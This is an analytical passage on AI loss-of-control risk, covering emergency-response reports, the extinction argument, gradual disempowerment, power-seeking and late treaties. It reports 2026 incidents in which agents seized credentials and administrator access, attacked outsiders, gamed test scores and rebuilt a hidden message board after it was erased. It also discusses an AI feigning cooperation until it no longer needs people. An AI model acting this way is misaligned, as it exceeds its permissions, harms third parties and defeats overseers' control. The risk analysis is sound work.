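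*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, RAND Corporation, 2025) recommends that governments and developers build strong safety cultures and design security into their systems from the start. OpenAI's experience supports the emphasis on culture. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand what was happening. They had the shared software store rebuilt, which happened to erase the messages, but the agents set up a new message board the same day.

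In *Infinite Potential*, another RAND team (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) ran an exercise four times in which participants played senior members of the US National Security Council facing a "robot insurgency". *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) describes a broad consensus in China that the country should plan for AI emergencies, and reports that a national standards committee there issued a response guide for generative AI services in September 2025.

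Officials would also need to agree on when an incident becomes an emergency. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes five warning levels. Level 0 is normal operation, and Level 1 covers warning signs seen only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 includes isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same problem. The incidents of 2026 probably belong at Level 2, since OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all found agents attacking outsiders to complete a task.

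The hardest practical step may be finding the computers to switch off, since nobody knows where all the AI chips are. If a halt had already brought most chips into declared buildings, emergency teams would know where to cut the power. The halt's monitoring system would be useful even if the halt failed to prevent an AI system from escaping, as long as that system could not disable the monitoring.

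### The argument that everyone would die

If nobody managed to stop a superintelligence, what happened next would depend on what it was trying to achieve. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book that people would not survive. Their argument has roughly four steps:

1. Training a system to succeed at difficult tasks also trains it to pursue goals persistently, because persistence is useful in almost any difficult task.
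2. Those goals will differ from what the developers intended. Evolution selected people for having descendants, but people use contraception and sweeten their drinks with chemicals that contain no energy.
3. A superintelligence could achieve almost any such goal better without people. It would have other uses for the energy and materials they need, and they might try to switch it off or build a rival.
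4. People would lose a conflict with something far more intelligent than they are.

A superintelligence could kill people without hating them, simply through the heat its industry gives off. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts of energy, while the Earth absorbs about 120,000 trillion watts of sunlight. If factories run by AI doubled the world's energy use every year, from sources such as nuclear fusion, their waste heat would equal the absorbed sunlight in less than 13 years. The Earth would then have to radiate twice as much heat, which would require its average surface temperature to rise from about 15 degrees Celsius to nearly 70. This simple estimate ignores changes in the atmosphere, which would probably make the warming worse.

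The incidents of 2026 lend some support to the first two steps. OpenAI's agents kept working on a broken task for days after a sensible employee would have reported it, and they pursued a high score when their developers wanted honest work. The fourth step is plausible for a system that is better than people at almost everything, though such a system would still need factories, robots or human helpers to act in the physical world.

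The weakest premise is that a superintelligence would care too little about people to spare them. Sparing them might take very little of the resources available to it, since the Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output. Developers also train models on human writing and try to teach them to care about people, so the models may have some concern for people even if their other goals are wrong. A few of OpenAI's agents refused on ethical grounds to join the attack.

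Yudkowsky has answered that an AI wouldn't necessarily spare people just because doing so would take few of its resources. A billionaire could give any stranger a hundred dollars without noticing, but usually doesn't. An AI's slight concern for people might also lead to something they would hate. People who were fond of wolves eventually bred pugs, and an AI that was fond of people might prefer creatures that were easier to please. These replies show that human survival is not guaranteed, but not that it is very unlikely.

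Yudkowsky and Soares are nearly certain of their conclusion, which requires near certainty about every step. Someone who gives each of the four steps a 90 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should put the risk at about 66 percent. Lowering the third step to 50 percent reduces the risk estimate to about 36 percent. That person would disagree strongly with the book and still have good reason to support a halt.

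Extinction is the one outcome that clearly could not be undone. If people could take back control at all, they would have to do it earlier, while the system still depended on them to run power stations and make chips. A system that understood this would have a reason to appear cooperative until it no longer needed people.

### Losing influence without a revolt

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control even if no AI system rebelled. It argues that economies, governments and cultures have served people partly because they have needed people to function. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas spread only if people repeat them. If AI systems take over these roles, institutions will have less reason to give people what they want.

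Competition could drive this process even if most people disliked it. A company that replaced its staff with cheaper AI would take business from one that didn't. The government would then collect more of its revenue from AI companies and less from wages, so it would depend less on its citizens, like some states that live on oil revenue. Voters might object, but by then AI systems could produce most of the news and political argument they saw. As people lost influence in one area, they would have less power to defend it in the others.

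This argument also has a weak point, because the process would take years and much of it would be visible. People could still own the companies, vote and ask their own AI advisers to warn them. To lose control permanently, they would have to fail to act together during all that time. Kulveit and colleagues reply that ownership and votes give people control only as far as institutions protect them, and that whoever holds back first is at a disadvantage. Governments have dealt with some problems of this kind, such as child labor, but usually after long delays.

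Gradual disempowerment could be undone in its early stages. Governments could require judges and officials to be human, tax AI companies to support citizens, or keep enough trained staff to run essential services without AI. Reversal would become harder as people lost the skills to run those services and the institutions that might order a reversal came to depend on AI. Control might not be lost on a single date, so people could miss the last realistic chance to act without noticing.

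A halt would leave existing AI systems in use, so it could slow this process but not stop it. The process would go further under plans that allow more capable systems. In the future that the AI Futures Project recommends, most Americans no longer have paid work by the mid-2030s, so they would need some source of influence besides their labor.

### If the systems in control treated people well

AI systems might also take control and treat people well. They could cure diseases, prevent wars and leave people largely free to live as they chose. Some people might prefer this to being governed by other people. MacAskill and Moorhouse reject the view that the future depends only on whether AI is aligned. Even if AI rulers treated people well, difficult questions would remain, such as who could change the rules.

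Such an outcome would depend on the systems' values, because people could no longer force them to keep a promise. Developers would have to get those values approximately right using methods that do not yet work reliably. The values would also have to survive competition, since a system that gave resources to people could lose ground to one that kept everything for itself.

Any concern AI systems had for people would also have to last as they designed their own successors. If each new generation had a 99 percent chance of keeping its predecessor's concern for people, the chance of it surviving 100 generations would be about 37 percent. At 99.9 percent, the chance rises to about 90 percent. A superintelligence might preserve its values far more reliably, because it would want its successors to share them. But it would then preserve its mistakes just as reliably, including moral errors that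 later generations of people would have corrected.

How AI systems came to power would be some evidence of their values. A system that seized control against people's wishes would already have overridden them on a very important question. If people handed over control deliberately, they could start with a trial period, keep separate control of the electricity supply and see whether the system accepted corrections. This would teach them much more about the system, though one waiting for full control could behave well until the trial ended.

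Only the AI systems could undo this arrangement. If they would let people switch them off, people would still have control in the sense that matters here. Otherwise, people would depend on the systems' goodwill indefinitely, however pleasant life was. If good treatment is likely, that is a reason to be less afraid of losing control, but it would not make the loss reversible.

### Whether a system needs drives to seek power

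Many people doubt that AI systems would take power or keep it, because these systems have no instincts. They argue that evolution gave humans and other animals a desire to survive and dominate, but nobody has given computers that desire. A system that wanted nothing for itself would, on this view, have no reason to seek control.

The usual explanation for why an AI system would seek power is that power is useful for almost any task. An agent with a difficult job will do better with more computers, money and access, and it will not finish if someone switches it off. It could therefore seek power without valuing power for its own sake.

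In practice, OpenAI's agents collected passwords and became administrators without being told to. Both helped them look for a way to pass the test. According to OpenAI, some stopped thinking about their own tasks and began gathering access and credentials that might be useful to the group. Nolan reports that Redwood Research described the agents' motive as seeking a high score rather than carrying out a long-term scheme.

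The same agents are weaker evidence that AI systems will try to keep power. METR found that some volunteered for experiments likely to ruin their own runs, because the results would help the others. They evidently had no strong instinct for self-preservation, but this gave little protection, since the group still gained administrator access to other people's computers.

Whether a system tries to keep power probably depends on how long its goal lasts. An agent that only has to retrieve a flag has no use for power once it has succeeded. One that must maximize a company's profits for as long as possible always has more to do, and it could not continue if it were switched off. Developers could reduce the danger by giving AI systems short tasks with clear endings and training them to stop when a task is impossible, as OpenAI now says it is doing. But customers also want agents that can run a business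 or a research program for months.

Gradual disempowerment requires only that people and companies keep choosing AI because it is cheaper or better, so it could happen even if AI systems had no drives.

### Why a late agreement would not help

For most dangers, late rules are much better than none. The Montreal Protocol took effect after chemicals had damaged the ozone layer, but the layer can recover once emissions fall. If a problem would do steady harm for 50 years, a complete solution that arrives a year late still prevents 98 percent of that harm.

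A treaty that took effect even one day after an irreversible loss of control might achieve nothing, because treaties work by restraining governments, companies and researchers, who would no longer be making the decisions. Inspectors could still visit data centers and governments could still cut off the supply of chips, but only while the AI systems were unable to stop them.

The value of a late agreement therefore depends on how likely people are to regain control. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that a loss of control would be permanent. An agreement that comes too late to prevent the loss can help only in the remaining 20 percent of cases, where people regain control, and only if they then use the agreement to avoid losing it again. A late agreement could still reduce other dangers, such as terrorists using AI, and it might slow gradual disempowerment if that had not gone too far.

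The incidents of 2026 were reversible, so governments still have time to act on these warnings, but the next incident may not be reversible.
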